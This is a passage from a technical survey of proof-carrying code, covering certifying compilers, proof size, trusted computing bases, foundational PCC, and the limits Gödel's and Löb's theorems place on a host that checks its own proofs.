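The comparison with fault isolation gives the best estimate of how much the run-time checks slow a filter, because both versions start from the same handwritten code. It slightly favors fault isolation, whose filters could read past the end of a packet. The Modula-3 comparison also includes the difference between hand-tuned code and compiler output. In Filter 4, for example, the position of the TCP port depends on a header length stored in the packet. Necula and Lee reduced the calculation to a shift, a mask and an addition on a word that the filter loads in one step, which a compiler would be unlikely to do. They measured everything outside the kernel, so the figures leave out the kernel's other work on each packet.

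Loops didn't make checking much slower. The file for the 39-instruction checksum routine was 1,610 bytes long, and its proof took 3.6 milliseconds to check.

### Compilers that supply the proof

To find the proofs for the filters, Necula and Lee wrote a theorem prover that they describe as "admittedly a toy". It took 5 to 10 seconds per filter. When it got stuck, the programmer had to supply a missing fact about arithmetic, such as that a number greater than 0 is also at least 0. The prover stored these facts, and after a while it could handle most practical packet filters without help. For the Standard ML function, Necula used Elf, a programming language based on LF. Running an Elf program means searching for an object of a given type, so he could find a proof of the verification condition by searching for an object of type `pf VC`.

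Necula doubted that this approach would work for programs of realistic size. He thought it more promising to have the compiler produce the proof. A program in a type-safe language has already passed a type checker, and the compiler tracks which variable is in which register. If it keeps the type and register information while it translates the program, it can use that information to show why the machine code is safe.

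*The Design and Implementation of a Certifying Compiler* (Necula and Lee, 1998) describes Touchstone, which compiles a type-safe subset of C into Alpha machine code. Touchstone annotates its output with the types of each function's arguments and results, and with an invariant for each loop that mostly lists register types. A theorem prover then proves the verification condition. Necula and Lee reused the verification-condition generator and the proof checker from their earlier system unchanged.

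### One array access, from source to proof

A program in Touchstone's language can add up the elements of an array `a` like this:

```
int i, s = 0;
for (i = 0; i < length(a); i++) {
    s += a[i];
}
return s;
```

Ordinary C lets a program read past the end of an array. In Touchstone's language, each use of `a[i]` includes an implicit check that i is at least 0 and less than the array's length. A simple compiler would put this check inside the loop and repeat it for every element.

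Touchstone removes the check because it can prove that i is always within bounds. The loop continues only while i is less than the length, which ensures the upper bound. Touchstone establishes the lower bound by examining every change the loop makes to i. Each is an increase, so i never falls below its starting value of 0. The compiler records this in the loop invariant.

In the machine code, a0 holds the address of the array, a1 its length, t0 the index i and v0 the total. Each element takes up four bytes. In a more readable notation, the code is:

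```
     v0 := 0
     t0 := 0
L1:  (invariant: v0 is an integer and t0 ≥ 0)
     t1 := t0 − a1
     if t1 ≥ 0, go to L2
     t1 := a0 + 4 × t0        address of a[i]
     t0 := t0 + 1
     t1 := word at t1         the array access
     v0 := v0 + t1
     go to L1
L2:  return
```

The only comparison left is the loop's own test. The program reads from a computed address, so the host needs a proof that the address is valid. The generator follows the code from L1 and expresses the address in terms of t0's value at the start of the round, so it doesn't matter that the program increases t0 before the read. The condition for the read is that a0 + 4 × t0 is safe to read, given the function's precondition, the invariant and the outcome of the branch.

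The policy has a rule for this: if e is the address of an array of n such elements, and i ≥ 0 and i < n, then the program may read the word at e + 4 × i. In LF, the rule is a constant that takes proofs of these three facts and produces a proof that the read is safe. The prover finds all three:

1. a0 is the address of an array of a1 integers. (The function's precondition.)
2. t0 ≥ 0. (The loop invariant.)
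3. t0 < a1. (The program did not jump to L2, so t0 − a1 < 0.)

A second rule establishes that the word is an integer, so the new total is also an integer. The prover must also show that the invariant still holds for the next round, which it does because t0 + 1 ≥ 0 whenever t0 ≥ 0.

Suppose a bug in the compiler changes the test, so that the program leaves the loop only when t1 > 0. The loop then runs one extra time and reads the word after the end of the array. The third fact becomes t0 ≤ a1, but the rule requires t0 < a1. When t0 equals a1, the condition is false, so the prover can't find a proof, and the developer learns about the bug without running the program.

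Necula and Lee argue that their theorem prover doesn't need help from a person, as theorem provers often do. Their compiler, Touchstone, removes a check only when its own simple analysis has shown that the check always succeeds. The prover then has to prove the same arithmetic facts, and it is better at arithmetic than the compiler.

Sometimes the compiler doesn't have enough information about the program to remove a check. If a function takes an array and an index as arguments, nothing inside the function shows that the index is valid. The programmer can write the bounds as a precondition of the function. The compiler then moves the check to the places where the function is called, and there it can often prove the check unnecessary.

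Necula and Lee tried Touchstone on eight programs, including image filters, a sorting routine and part of a decompression program. The compiled programs were on average about 10% faster than those from the GNU C compiler and about 12% slower than those from DEC's own compiler, neither of which checks array bounds. Touchstone removed every bounds check from six of the programs, using one-line preconditions in three of them. The other two, a string search and the decompression program, compute their array indices from the contents of other data structures. Proving that those indices stay in bounds would have required complicated facts about the whole program, so Touchstone left those checks in, which kept the programs safe but made them slower.

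Compilation took 72% of the total time, and finding proofs took 22%. Generating the verification condition and checking the proof, the only steps a host has to repeat, took about 3% each.

The proofs also helped find mistakes in the compiler. Most compiler bugs produced unsafe code for at least one test program, and the prover then failed to find a proof. Necula and Lee came across only one bug that this process missed. A proof of type safety doesn't show that the compiled program performs the same computation as the source program, so a compiler that turned the addition in the loop above into a subtraction would still produce code with a valid proof.

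*A certifying compiler for Java* (Colby, Lee and colleagues, 2000) presents Special J, a compiler of this kind for Java. *A Proof-Carrying Code Architecture for Java* (Colby, Lee and Necula, 2000) describes a complete system around such a compiler. The developer's tool translates Java bytecode, the form in which Java programs are normally distributed, into machine code for Intel processors. It stores the proof in a separate section of the file, and ordinary software ignores that section. The host checks the proof, installs the program and discards the proof.

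Colby and colleagues planned a demonstration comparing a small graphics program in three forms: as bytecode, as unchecked machine code from a C compiler, and as machine code with a proof. They would also tamper with the proof-carrying version in various ways to show that the host rejects it. The host's software had been stable for several months by then, but the compiler was unfinished. It didn't yet handle threads, load new classes while a program was running, or remove array-bounds checks.

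### Lighter certificates

If the policy is only type safety, the producer may not need to send a full proof. Java bytecode already contains type declarations, and the host's bytecode verifier uses them to check that each instruction receives values of the right type. Necula regards this as a simple form of proof-carrying code. One of Sun's Java systems, the KVM, also requires the producer to include loop invariants, which makes the verifier simpler and faster.

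Typed assembly language, which Greg Morrisett, David Walker and Karl Crary introduced in 1998, extends this idea to assembly language, the readable form of machine instructions. The producer labels the places in the code that a jump can reach and states what types the registers must have there. The checker starts from those types and updates them after each instruction. At each jump, it compares the current types with those stated at the target label. The types at the top of a loop act as the loop invariant. The producer doesn't have to send a proof of each step because the checker can derive it.

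A lighter certificate is smaller and easier to produce, but it can only establish what its types can express. The types in Java bytecode can't express the rule that a program may write to its data word only if the tag is not zero. They also can't express that an array index is within bounds, so a Java system has to check the index at run time. In 1998, Necula and Lee noted that typed assembly language could now handle registers that hold values of different types at different times, but still had trouble with code from which the compiler had removed bounds checks. In the array example, a type checker would have to establish both that t0 is an integer and that it is less than a1.

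Type annotations can also help to prove a compiler correct. In *Verified Bytecode Verification and Type-Certifying Compilation*, Klein and Strecker describe a compiler for a subset of Java that produces a type certificate along with the bytecode. They used the proof assistant Isabelle to prove that the bytecode is always type correct. Their proof covers every program the compiler accepts, whereas Touchstone needs a new proof for each program it compiles. But changing a verified compiler may require repairing its proof, while most changes to Touchstone's compiler require no change to the software that certifies its output.

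### Making proofs smaller

Touchstone's proofs were on average 2.5 times as large as the code, and the annotations added another 30%. General-purpose compression roughly halved the proofs. This would still be a lot of extra data for a large program sent over a slow network or stored on a smartcard.

Much of the space goes to repetition. The formula F ⇒ (F ∧ F) contains F three times, but the LF proof of it contains F six times:

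```
impi F (and F F) (λx:pf F. andi F F x x)
```

F may be a long formula, and larger proofs repeat it more often. For a formula that joins n copies of F with "and", Necula calculates that the LF proof contains between about n log n and n²/2 copies, depending on how the formula groups them. If the formula has 1,024 copies, the proof has between about 10,000 and 500,000. The repetition also slows the host down, because it has to check every copy and compare it with the original.

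Necula's solution is *implicit LF*, in which the producer leaves out the repeated parts and marks the gaps with asterisks:

```
impi * * (λx:*. andi * * x x)
```

The host can fill in the gaps because it already has the verification condition. In this example, the proof must have type `pf (impl F (and F F))`. The constant `impi` produces objects of type `pf (impl p r)`, so p must be F and r must be `and F F`. The function must then turn a proof of F into a proof of F ∧ F, so x has type `pf F`. By the same reasoning, both gaps after `andi` are F. The checker fills in the gaps as it goes, so it never has to build the full proof in memory. It also doesn't need to check the parts it copies from the verification condition, since the host's own generator produced them.

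Necula and Rahul (2001), in *Oracle-based checking of untrusted software*, went much further and removed almost everything from the proof. Their checker does the searching itself. It starts with the formula to be proved, finds rules whose conclusion matches it, and then tries to prove whatever the chosen rule requires. If several rules match, a checker on its own might have to try them all, which makes finding a proof slow. The producer has already done this search, so the certificate only has to record which rule to choose each time. It does this with a string of bits, which Necula and Rahul call an *oracle*.

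In Necula's policy for lists, for example, the host may need a proof that an address is valid. Only one rule has a conclusion of this form, so the checker applies it without using any bits from the certificate. That rule requires the address to be a pointer of the right type. If two rules could prove this, one bit is enough to choose between them, and three bits can choose among eight rules. The certificate contains no formulas or rule names.

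The host doesn't have to trust the oracle, because a wrong bit only makes the checker try a different one of the host's own rules. The checker then either fails to complete the proof or finds another valid proof of the same formula. The host must still trust the program that carries out the search, which replaces the LF type checker in the trusted base.

Necula and Rahul found that oracles for type safety in machine code compiled from Java averaged 12% of the size of the code. They describe this as a 30-fold improvement over earlier ways of writing proofs, which implies that the earlier proofs were about 3.6 times as large as the code. That is roughly in line with Touchstone's ratio of 2.5. But in 2000 Colby and colleagues had already reported proofs only 10–40% of the size of the code for their Java system. Compared with those, oracles of 12% are about a threefold improvement at best.

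## Reducing what has to be trusted

In Necula and Lee's design, the trusted base consists of the verification-condition generator, the proof rules, the proof checker, and the compiler and processor they depend on. These parts are not small in a working system. *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* (Appel, 2001) reports that the generator at Cedilla Systems, the company behind the Java compiler Special J, was 23,000 lines of C.

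Andrew Appel and his colleagues at Princeton tried to find out how small the trusted base could be. They kept the proof checker, removed the generator, and stopped treating the typing rules as axioms.

### A valid proof from a false rule

The checker takes the host's proof rules as given, so it can't detect a false one. In the example of the function that adds up a list, suppose the host stores the empty list as the number 0 and any other list as the address of a two-word cell. A correct rule lets a program read the word at address a if a is a list and a is not 0. Now suppose the policy's designer forgets to require that a is not 0.

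A producer sends a program that reads the first word of the list in r0 without testing whether the list is empty. The certificate contains this proof:

1. r0 holds a list. (The host guarantees this.)
2. If a is a list, the program may read the word at a. (The faulty rule.)
3. The program may read the word at r0. (From 1 and 2.)

When the host passes the program an empty list, the program reads address 0, which the designer meant to protect. The generator computed the right formula, and each step of the proof follows from the rules. Checking the certificate more carefully would not help, because the mistake is in the policy.

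### The error in Special J

Special J had an error of this kind. *A Type-Preserving Compiler Infrastructure* (League, 2002) reports that one of Special J's axioms was faulty and that nobody noticed for more than three years.

The error concerned method calls. A Java object contains a pointer to a table of its class's methods. To carry out `x.toString()`, the machine code fetches the table from x, fetches the method from the table, and calls the method with x as an argument, so that the method operates on x. The call is safe only if the object passed to the method has the same class at run time as the object that supplied the method. League (2003), in *Typed compilation of objects*, calls this condition an invariant that the type system has to capture.

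League's example has two parameters, x and y, both declared as `Object`, the class that includes every Java object. The program fetches `toString` from x but passes it y. He then chooses the two objects to do as much harm as possible:

- x belongs to a class `Ref`, which has one field, an array of bytes. Its `toString` method writes 42 into element 13 of that array.
- y belongs to a class `Int`, which has one field, a whole number, in the same position.

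The method should receive the address of an array but receives the number instead. It uses the number as an address and writes 42 at a fixed distance from it. Because the attacker chose the number, they can overwrite a byte almost anywhere in the program's memory.

Special J's types described a method by its class and its signature (the types of its arguments and result). Because x and y have the same declared class, a rule based only on declared classes accepts the bad call as well as the good one. League's own compiler gives the unknown run-time class of x a private name. The method fetched from x accepts only objects of that privately named type, and y has a different type, so the bad call fails the type check. League built these types from standard type theory, which he could prove sound, rather than adding axioms about Java.

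### Starting from the machine

In 2000, Appel and Amy Felty proposed a more general remedy called *foundational proof-carrying code*. The host publishes a definition of its processor and a definition of safety, and nothing else about programs. If a producer wants to use a typing rule, the certificate must include a proof of the rule.

Both definitions are written in higher-order logic, in which a formula can refer to "every function" or "every set" as well as "every number". With a few axioms of arithmetic, this logic can express most of modern mathematics, so it can also describe a processor.

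Appel describes the machine's state with two functions from whole numbers to whole numbers. The function r gives the contents of each register, including the program counter, and m gives the contents of each memory address. An instruction is a relation between the state before it, (r, m), and the state after it, (r′, m′). This is his definition of the instruction that loads the word at address r(j) + c into register i:

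```
load(i, j, c):
    r′(i) = m(r(j) + c)
  ∧ readable(r(j) + c)
  ∧ r′(x) = r(x) for every x ≠ i
  ∧ m′ = m
```

The second line is the safety policy. As in Necula and Lee's abstract machine, a forbidden access leaves the machine with no next step.

The processor doesn't see instructions by name, only numbers in memory, so the host must also define which number stands for which instruction. In one of Appel's illustrations, the addition that puts r(j) + r(k) in register i has the code

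3 · 2^26 + i · 2^21 + j · 2^16 + k

The number 203,554,819 therefore encodes an instruction that adds registers 2 and 3 and puts the result in register 1. Because the logic includes this decoding, the proof is about the numbers that the processor will execute, and the host doesn't have to trust an assembler. The designers can safely leave instructions out of the definition, although this inconveniences compiler writers. A program that uses a missing instruction has no next step at that point, so it can't get a certificate.

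A state is *safe* if every state that the machine can reach from it has a next state. A program is safe if, wherever in memory the host loads it, the machine starts in a safe state. For a program consisting of four numbers, the producer has to prove a statement such as:

safe(8420; 2837; 2938; 2384)

The host no longer needs a generator and only has to write the program's own numbers into the formula. The certificate now contains the reasoning about preconditions and substitutions that the generator used to perform, so a mistake in that reasoning makes the proof fail.

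### A typing rule as a lemma

To prove a typing rule, the producer must first define what a type is. In the simplest version of Appel and Felty's approach, a *value* is a pair (m, x) of a memory and a number, usually an address in that memory. A *type* is a set of such values. If addresses 108 and 109 in m contain 5 and 7, then (m, 108) represents the pair ⟨5, 7⟩.

For two types A and B, we can define the type A × B, whose members are pairs, as follows. The value (m, x) belongs to A × B if:

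- readable(x) and readable(x + 1) are true;
- (m, m(x)) belongs to A;
- (m, m(x + 1)) belongs to B.

In an older system, the rule for reading the first field of a pair was an axiom: if x has type A × B, the program may read the word at x, and that word has type A. Here the rule must be proved. Assume that (m, x) belongs to A × B. By the definition of A × B, readable(x) is true, so the load instruction has a next step. Also, (m, m(x)) belongs to A, so the register contains a value of type A after the load. This proves the rule for all types A and B.

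The faulty list rule can't be proved this way. A list is either 0 or the address of a cell that contains an element and another list. To prove that every list is readable, the producer would have to prove readable(0), which is false if the policy forbids reading address 0.

The host also no longer has to choose a type system. A producer with a new language can define its types, prove the typing rules and send the proofs. Appel considers this flexibility an advantage, along with the smaller trusted base.

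### Types that mention themselves

The definition of a list in the last example was circular because it used the word "list". For lists, this is easy to fix. Applying the definition to the empty set gives the set containing only the empty list. Applying it to that set gives all lists with at most one element, the next application gives all lists with at most two, and so on. Each set contains the one before, and their union is the type of lists.

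This fails if the type occurs as the argument of a function. Appel's example is a type `exp` for which some values contain a function from `exp` to `exp`. The first set is again empty. Every function is safe on all members of the empty set, because there are none, so the next set contains every function. But a function in the set after that must be safe on all of those functions, and far fewer are, so the sets grow and shrink instead of converging.

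Such types are unusual in functional programs, but object-oriented programs depend on them. As League's example shows, a method takes its own object as an argument, so the object's type contains functions that accept that same type. Appel and Felty's first model couldn't represent these types.

Appel and David McAllester solved the problem with *step-indexing*. They replaced the question "does v have type A?" with "could a program find out within k steps that v does not have type A?" A type becomes a set of pairs ⟨k, v⟩, where k is a whole number and v is a value. If ⟨k, v⟩ is in the set, a program that runs for fewer than k steps can't tell v from a true member of the type. For a small functional language, two of the definitions are:

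- ⟨k, (v, w)⟩ belongs to A × B if, for every j < k, ⟨j, v⟩ belongs to A and ⟨j, w⟩ belongs to B.
- ⟨k, f⟩ belongs to A → B if, for every j < k and every ⟨j, v⟩ in A, applying f to v is safe for j steps and any result it reaches in that time passes as a B for the steps that remain.

Both definitions depend only on numbers smaller than k. To decide whether a value belongs to `exp` at 10, we need to know what belongs to `exp` at 9 and below, and this chain ends at 0, so the definition is no longer circular. The method works because a program always needs at least one step to take a value out of a pair or to call a function.

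For example, a chain of three list cells might end with the number 999 where there should be another list. The chain counts as a list at k = 0, because any pair does, and it still counts at k = 1 and k = 2. At k = 3, applying the definition leads to 999, which is not a list, so the chain fails at that k and every higher one.

A value truly has a type if it passes for every k. It follows that a well-typed program is safe. A program that has its type for some k greater than n can't get stuck within n steps, and a well-typed program has its type for every k, so it can't get stuck after any number of steps.

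Values that a program can overwrite caused more trouble. The model has to record the type that each memory address must keep. But a type is a set of values, values now include these records, and the records contain types, so the collection of all types would have to be larger than itself. This problem stumped the Princeton group for over a year. In 2001 Appel had a tentative solution, which stores a number encoding the type instead of the type itself. He remarks that the group's habit of machine-checking proofs before submitting papers had "saved us from some embarrassment" with this problem.

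### A checker of 2,668 lines

Appel, Michael and colleagues (2003), in *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, set out to build the smallest checker that could do a real job. Their checker, called Flit, receives machine code for the Sparc processor with a proof in LF, checks the proof and runs the program. They counted every line that the host has to trust, leaving out blank lines and comments:

| What the host trusts | Lines |
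|---|---|
| **Definitions and axioms, in LF** | |
| Logic | 135 |
| Arithmetic | 160 |
| Which numbers encode which Sparc instructions | 460 |
| What each instruction does | 1,005 |
| What "safe" means | 105 |
| **Checking program, in C** | |
| Parser for the definitions | 428 |
| Type checking and comparison of terms | 167 |
| Storing the proof as a graph | 111 |
| Main program, input and output, error messages | 97 |
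| **Total** | **2,668** |

The description of the Sparc takes up more than half of the total. The algorithm that decides whether a proof is valid is 167 lines long.

A concern about bugs motivated the count. Drew Dean and colleagues had found about one security-relevant bug per 3,000 lines of source code in the first web browsers that could run Java programs. The Princeton group also measured the trusted code in various Java systems at between 50,000 and 200,000 lines, and in Special J at 36,000. At the browsers' rate, Special J would contain about twelve such bugs and the Princeton system fewer than one. This estimate is rough because a line describing a Sparc instruction is not much like a line of browser code. Appel and colleagues call the number of lines a crude measure, though better than none. The argument that a person can read 2,668 lines carefully doesn't depend on any bug rate.

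To keep the number of trusted lines down, Appel and colleagues gave up conveniences that other systems offer. Necula's checker fills in parts of a proof that the producer has left out, which makes proofs smaller. Appel and colleagues considered this too complicated for a minimal checker and required complete proofs, though a proof can store a repeated part once and refer back to it. Their definitions also had to be complete. They had written them in about 1,700 lines with Twelf, an implementation of LF that works out missing types. Trusting this feature would have added about 5,000 lines, and letting Twelf write out the missing types would have expanded the definitions to 11,000. They rewrote the definitions by hand instead, which added 124 lines.

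Some additions made the whole system easier to trust. Without a parser, the program would have had to contain the definitions as a graph of 22,270 nodes, which nobody could read. Built-in arithmetic on 32-bit numbers took 55 lines of C and avoided the need for millions of separate axioms such as 10 + 2 = 12.

The amount of code that must be trusted depends on what the program needs while it runs. If a program relies on the host's garbage collector, which recovers memory that the program has finished with, a bug in the collector can break safety even if the program's proof is valid. Appel wanted to move such components into the code that the type checker covers, so that a bug in one could make a program compute the wrong result but not access memory outside its own.

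### What the smaller base costs

With a small trusted base, the producer must supply much longer proofs. By 2001 the group had written about 30,000 lines of machine-checked proof. Appel and colleagues tested Flit on a sample proof that covered only lemmas for later use in proofs about real Sparc programs. Written out in full, the sample proof had 287,285 lines, and as a graph it had 4.2 million nodes. Flit checked it in about ten seconds on a 1 GHz Pentium III.

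No producer would want to send a proof of that size with every program. Appel and colleagues therefore planned to have the producer first send proofs of the typing rules, which the host would check once. After that, each program would need only type annotations, and the host would apply the proved rules to them. A preliminary version added 366 lines of C. A full type system for machine code would have about a thousand fairly complex rules, and people would have to prove every one.

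*Interfacing Compilers, Proof Checkers, and Proofs for Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* (Wu, 2005) describes the first complete prototype. The prototype compiles programs in the core of the language ML into Sparc code with type annotations, which Flit checks. Five years after Appel and Felty's proposal, the proof that the typing rules are sound was "nearly complete". The host has to trust each rule as an axiom until the proof of that rule is finished.

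### Proving the generator correct

A host can also keep its generator and have someone prove that it is correct. A full generator can be large (one had 23,000 lines of C), and Appel thought in 2001 that a machine-checked proof of one would be "a daunting task". Martin Wildmoser, Tobias Nipkow and colleagues wrote a smaller generator in the proof assistant Isabelle and proved that if its formula for a program is provable, the program is safe. They tried it on a simple assembly language with a policy against arithmetic overflow.

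The proof of the generator covers all programs, so each certificate only has to prove the generator's formula, as in Necula and Lee's design. In foundational proof-carrying code, the certificate and the lemmas it uses must carry the argument all the way down to the machine. The two approaches leave the host with different things to trust:

| | Original design | Foundational | Generator proved in Isabelle |
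|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of the machine and of safety | trusted | trusted | trusted |
| Generator | trusted | not needed | proved |
| Typing rules | trusted | proved | proved |
| Software that checks proofs | the host's checker | the host's checker | the host's checker and Isabelle's core |
| Software that turns the source into a running program | C compiler | C compiler | Isabelle's translation into a programming language, and that language's compiler |

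A verified generator makes certificates simpler, but it limits the producer to the rules that the host's designers have proved. A producer who wants a new type system has to ask the designers to extend their proof.

### The compiler beneath the checker

The item in the bottom row of the table is harder to remove than the others. The host runs the machine code that a compiler made from the checker's source code, so the checker can still be wrong even if every line of its source is correct.

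In 1984, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed the danger of trusting a compiler. He described a C compiler with two hidden additions. When it compiles the program that asks users for their passwords, it inserts a secret password that always works. When it compiles a new version of the C compiler, it inserts both additions into the new version. The attacker can then delete the additions from the compiler's source code. Anyone who reads the source will find nothing wrong, but compiling it with the existing compiler will produce another compromised one.

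A compiler of this kind could recognise a proof checker and make it accept any certificate that contains a certain number. Reading the checker's source would not reveal this. Appel and colleagues suggest reading the compiler's output instead. Flit compiles to about 3,900 Sparc instructions, so a patient person could compare them with the 803 lines of C. Nobody could do this for a Java system of 100,000 lines. The group chose C partly to make the comparison easier, since its machine code resembles the source more closely than that of a language like ML. For the same reason, Flit uses no library functions and makes only two requests to the operating system, one to read its input and one to exit. The reader still has to trust the processor and whatever tool displays the machine code.

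Randy Pollack, who studied how far people should believe machine-checked proofs, thought a compiler bug was unlikely to make a checker accept a wrong proof. Appel and colleagues reply that this assumes nobody is trying to exploit such a bug. A mathematician's mistaken proof would trigger the bug only by accident, but an attacker can study a copy of the checker and its compiler, find a bug, and construct a proof that triggers it.

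### What a second checker adds

Pollack suggested checking a proof several times, with the same checker compiled by different compilers. A host can go further and use checkers written by different people. A false proof then has to pass every checker, and two independent programs are unlikely to have the same bug.

Proof assistants that mathematicians use have had the kind of bug an attacker would look for. In 2015, the developers of Coq, now called Rocq, fixed one in a component that speeds up calculations inside proofs. If a data type had more than 256 cases, the component could confuse two of them, and a user could use this to prove a false statement. A second checker that calculated in the ordinary, slower way would have rejected the proof.

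The Princeton researchers could run their proofs through both Twelf and Flit. Over several years, they had found bugs that made Twelf reject valid proofs, but none that made it accept an invalid one. They acknowledge that they hadn't attacked Twelf as an adversary would.

A second checker can reveal errors in the first, but not in the definitions and axioms that both use. In the Princeton system, these make up more than two thirds of the trusted lines. Any number of correct checkers would have accepted a certificate that used Special J's faulty axiom.

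Appel and colleagues could have tried to prove their checker correct, but the proof would need its own checker, and they doubted that they could find a smaller one. To find errors in the definitions, they suggest testing them against the hardware. One could derive a simulator from the description of the Sparc, run programs on both the simulator and a real machine, and compare the results. One could also compare the decoding rules with the output of an ordinary Sparc disassembler, which translates numbers back into named instructions. Such tests can't cover every case, but they can catch a mistake in the machine's description that would otherwise affect every proof about the machine.

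## Why the host need not prove its own reliability

On the Princeton project's web page, Appel poses the question "do you have a proof that your proof-checker is sound?" His group kept its checker small enough for people to read line by line instead of proving it sound, because that proof would need another checker.

Proof-carrying code works without a proof that everything the checker accepts is true, because a host that checks one certificate at a time never uses such a proof. The host's logic can describe the checker, which is a program, but theorems by Kurt Gödel and Martin Löb rule out proving this within that logic. The theorems matter to a host that wants to approve in advance every program whose certificate will pass.

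### What a theory can prove about itself

A *theory* is a set of axioms and rules of reasoning, written precisely enough for a machine to recognise a valid proof. We assume that the host's theory, T, includes basic arithmetic, as the higher-order logic of foundational proof-carrying code does. A proof is a finite string of symbols, and a number can encode each one, just as a number encodes a Sparc instruction. "There is a proof of φ in T" is therefore a statement about numbers that T can express. The usual symbol for this statement is □φ.

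T is *consistent* if it doesn't prove a contradiction such as 0 = 1. The statement "not □(0 = 1)" therefore expresses T's consistency, and logicians write it as Con(T). Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, is that if T is consistent, it can't prove Con(T).

A *reflection principle* is a statement of the form □φ ⇒ φ: if T proves φ, then φ is true. Anyone who trusts T would accept it for every φ. Löb showed in 1955 how little of this T can prove:

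If T proves □φ ⇒ φ, then T proves φ.

So T proves the reflection principle only for statements that it can prove anyway. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, illustrates this with the Riemann Hypothesis, an unsolved conjecture about prime numbers. If T proved the modest-looking claim "If T proves the Riemann Hypothesis, then the hypothesis is true", it would also prove the hypothesis itself. If the hypothesis is false, T would then have proved a falsehood.

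The derivation is short. It needs four facts about provability, which Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, calls the Löb conditions:

- *Self-reference.* For any φ there is a sentence ψ for which T proves that ψ is equivalent to □ψ ⇒ φ. In words, ψ amounts to "if this sentence is provable, then φ".
- *Distribution.* T proves □(P ⇒ Q) ⇒ (□P ⇒ □Q), because joining a proof of P ⇒ Q to a proof of P gives a proof of Q.
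- *Necessitation.* If T proves P, then T proves □P. The proof of P is a finite object, and T can verify it by calculation.
- *Introspection.* T proves □P ⇒ □□P, which is the previous fact stated inside T.

Now suppose that T proves □φ ⇒ φ. Then T also proves each of these lines:

1. □ψ ⇒ □(□ψ ⇒ φ). (Self-reference, necessitation and distribution.)
2. □ψ ⇒ (□□ψ ⇒ □φ). (From 1, by distribution.)
3. □ψ ⇒ □□ψ. (Introspection.)
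4. □ψ ⇒ □φ. (From 2 and 3.)
5. □ψ ⇒ φ. (From 4 and the supposition.)
6. ψ. (Line 5 is what ψ amounts to.)
7. □ψ. (From 6, by necessitation.)
8. φ. (From 5 and 7.)

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case of Löb's theorem in which φ is 0 = 1. Since 0 = 1 is false, □(0 = 1) ⇒ 0 = 1 is equivalent to Con(T). If T proved Con(T), then by Löb's theorem T would prove 0 = 1.

### Following a proof and trusting a theory

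The six-line proof that a filter may read the word at offset 8 is about packets, offsets and the number 64, and none of its lines mentions T or proofs. A reader who accepts the host's guarantees and the rules of arithmetic can follow the lines to the conclusion that the word is safe to read, without assuming that whatever T proves is true. The host does the same thing mechanically when it checks a certificate.

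The rules must still be sound. If one of them is false, as in Special J, the host may run a harmful program. But if the rules are sound, the guarantee holds whether or not T can prove that they are.

Learning only that a proof exists is different from checking the proof. In *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, Weaver (2013) imagines a machine that may act once it has established some statement A. It builds an assistant to search for proofs in the same theory, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. The machine has now established □A, the statement that A is provable. To get from □A to A, it needs □A ⇒ A, which it can prove only if it can already prove A. So it has to get the assistant's proof and check it line by line.

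Weaver finds this paradoxical, because the machine can determine the result of the check in advance. A host, by contrast, can't determine in advance whether the producer's claim to have a proof is true, so it would have to check the proof anyway, and the certificate contains the lines to check.

Once the host has a proof of φ, it also has the reflection principle for φ, "if T proves φ, then φ is true", because a conditional follows trivially from its consequent. Löb's theorem therefore doesn't rule out anything the host needs for the program it is checking.

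### Policies that say "never"

A safety policy usually forbids something at every step of a run, such as writing to a protected address. A host would therefore need a reflection principle only for statements of the form "no step ever does X". Even this restricted principle is equivalent to T's consistency, so the restriction doesn't help.

Suppose a theory T proves that a program never writes to a protected address, but the program does so at step 5,000 of some run. Someone could write out those 5,000 steps, and T could verify them by calculation. T would then prove both that the program never writes there and that it does, so T would be inconsistent. So if T is consistent, every statement of this form that it proves is true. Conversely, an inconsistent T proves every statement, including false ones of this form.

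*Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (2023) notes that S₂¹, a weak theory of arithmetic, is enough to prove that the restricted reflection principle is equivalent to Con(T). Any T that a host is likely to use can therefore prove this equivalence too. If T could prove the restricted reflection principle, it could also prove Con(T), which Gödel's theorem rules out.

Because of the equivalence, to rely on certificates of this kind, the people who run the host only have to believe that T is consistent, which is a weaker assumption than believing that everything T proves is true.

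A policy that says something must eventually happen requires more trust. Suppose we add the axiom "PA is inconsistent" to Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. If PA is consistent, then by Gödel's theorem the enlarged theory is too. But it proves that a program searching for a contradiction in PA will eventually find one and stop, when in fact the program runs forever. To rule out such mistakes, people have to believe a stronger reflection principle, which covers statements that a certain number exists, such as the number of the step at which a program stops. *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016) describes this principle and the condition for its truth, that the theory T proves no false statement of that kind. The packet-filter policy avoids the issue by forbidding backward jumps.

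### A filter and a loader

Suppose a producer sends a packet filter p with a certificate. The certificate has to prove safe(p), in Appel's notation, which is a statement about the numbers that make up the program and what the processor does with them. Neither Gödel's nor Löb's theorem prevents the host from checking this proof and then running the filter.

Suppose the producer sends a *loader*, a program that takes another program p and a certificate c and runs its own copy of the checker on them. If c is a valid proof in T of safe(p), the loader starts p. Otherwise it stops. An operator might want a loader so that users can add programs without going back to the kernel each time.

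The loader is safe only if every program it starts is safe, so its certificate has to prove:

for every program p, □safe(p) ⇒ safe(p)

Logicians call a reflection principle that begins with "for every" *uniform*. No consistent T can prove this one. Let q be a program whose only instruction writes to address 0, which the policy protects. T can prove that q is not safe. If T also proved the reflection principle, it could apply it to q and conclude that safe(q) has no proof in T. An inconsistent theory proves every statement, so a theory that cannot prove safe(q) is consistent. T would therefore have proved its own consistency, which by Gödel's theorem is possible only if T is inconsistent.

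If T is consistent and the loader's checker works, the loader never starts an unsafe program, so it is itself safe. The host still has to reject it because no certificate for it exists.

T can still prove every individual case of the statement "if c is a valid proof of safe(p), then p is safe", for any program p and certificate c. If c is not valid, T can show this by calculation, and the statement holds because its condition fails. If c is valid, then c itself is a proof in T that p is safe. T can also prove that every one of these cases has a proof. But to go from "every case has a proof" to "every case is true", T would again need a reflection principle. Weaver shows that no consistent theory containing PA can take this step in general. His example is the statement "g is not a proof of 0 = 1", where g is a number. T proves that every instance is provable, but the claim about all g together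 is Con(T).

T can prove the slightly weaker claim that the loader never starts a program without a valid certificate, which is an ordinary fact about the loader's code. The people who run the host can add the missing step because they already believe that T is consistent.

### Running the loader anyway

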